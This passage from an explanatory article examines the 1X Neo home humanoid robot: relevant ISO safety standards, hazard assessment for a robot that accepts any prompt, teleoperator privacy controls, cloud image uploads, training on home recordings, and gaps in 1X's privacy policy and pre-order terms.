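The closest existing standard is ISO 13482, published in 2014, which sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots", a category that fits Neo fairly well. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, including humanoids. Such robots need their own rules partly because cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, makes a two-legged robot fall over.

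More general guides list dangers for writers of product standards to consider. ISO/IEC Guide 50 covers child safety, and Guide 51 also includes property damage in its definition of harm. Chang and colleagues used both guides, along with British housing rules and insurance surveys, to compile an initial list of 57 possible causes of harm. They had to leave out some that their simulator couldn't represent, such as clothing catching fire, which is a concern for a robot that irons.

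A manufacturer normally assesses safety by listing how people will use a product, including likely misuse, and reducing the risk of each use. This works for a product with few uses, such as a toaster, but nobody can list everything people might ask of a robot that accepts any prompt. 1X would therefore probably have to limit what Neo is allowed to do. For example, it could make Neo keep hot and sharp tools away from people, whatever the prompt. An independent assessment of such limits would be much better evidence of safety than a demonstration film.

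### Who can see inside the home?

According to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), the operators are 1X employees in the United States. The Jerusalem Post reports that an operator can't take control without the owner's approval, that the software can blur people, and that owners can define no-go zones. The rings on Neo's ears also change colour when an operator is in control.

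These controls are useful, and 1X could easily demonstrate them, but they have limits. A no-go zone keeps Neo out of the bedroom, though its cameras may still see in through an open door. Blurring hides a person's face but also makes it harder for an operator to tell whether a child is about to grab the iron. Whoever or whatever is brushing a person's hair needs a clear view of the head.

Images can also leave the house when no operator is involved. The January setup sent a camera frame to a server for every clip, or 720 pictures of the home for each hour of movement. 1X built this system with the cloud company Verda, so the pictures may pass through another company's computers. Redwood needs to send fewer images because it runs inside the robot. 1X has not said whether it would blur people before sending a frame, or how long the server would keep each frame.

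1X also wants recordings for training. Børnich told The Wall Street Journal that if you buy Neo, it is because "you're OK with that social contract". The buyer may accept this, but guests, children and cleaners have not agreed to be recorded. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* points out that the Chinese company Unitree has proposed a similar arrangement to its customers, so choosing another robot may not avoid the problem.

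### What critics say, and what the terms cover

In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee says the data at stake ranges from where people keep their dish soap to live video of their children. She says users should know how to have their data deleted, but it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" data from a model already trained on it. She also warns that recordings could be sought through a subpoena or search warrant, or obtained by an intruder.

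1X replies in its FAQ that it doesn't use the data to profile customers, doesn't sell it, and lets them opt out of helping to improve Neo. This answers part of the criticism. Opting out presumably keeps future recordings out of training, but it can't remove what a model has already learned. It also doesn't stop an operator from seeing the room during a chore.

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 47% were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 39% called it awful and a breach of privacy, and under 6% were happy with it. The poll was not a random sample, but readers of a technology site might be more open to the idea than most people.

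The written terms cover much less than the FAQ. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated on 27 October, covers contact details, payments, cookies and browsing. It does not mention the robot's cameras, microphones or operators, and it gives no fixed period for keeping data. Customers must still accept it to reserve a Neo, under 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025). Those terms also state that product specifications are not a warranty, and they limit 1X's liability under the pre-order to the deposit.

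Customers will receive separate Terms of Sale when they buy, which may properly cover camera footage, injuries and damage. They can cancel and get their deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, so it would help if 1X published the terms before then.

1X's privacy policy allows the company to sell or transfer personal information as part of a merger or acquisition, which matters more since its talks with SoftBank. If the same rule applied to recordings from Neo, a new owner could acquire videos of thousands of homes, even though 1X promises not to sell such data. 1X could resolve this by writing the promise into Neo's sales contract and making it binding on any buyer of the company.

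None of these terms would bind hackers. Fortune (2025) notes that Neo is still a walking robot with cameras, whatever guardrails 1X promises, and has also reported on a man who accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. A hacked Neo could film a room, as a hacked vacuum can, and could also unlock the front door. 1X's controls limit what its own operators can do. They help against an intruder only if they work inside the robot, where someone who has taken over the app or the server can't switch them off.
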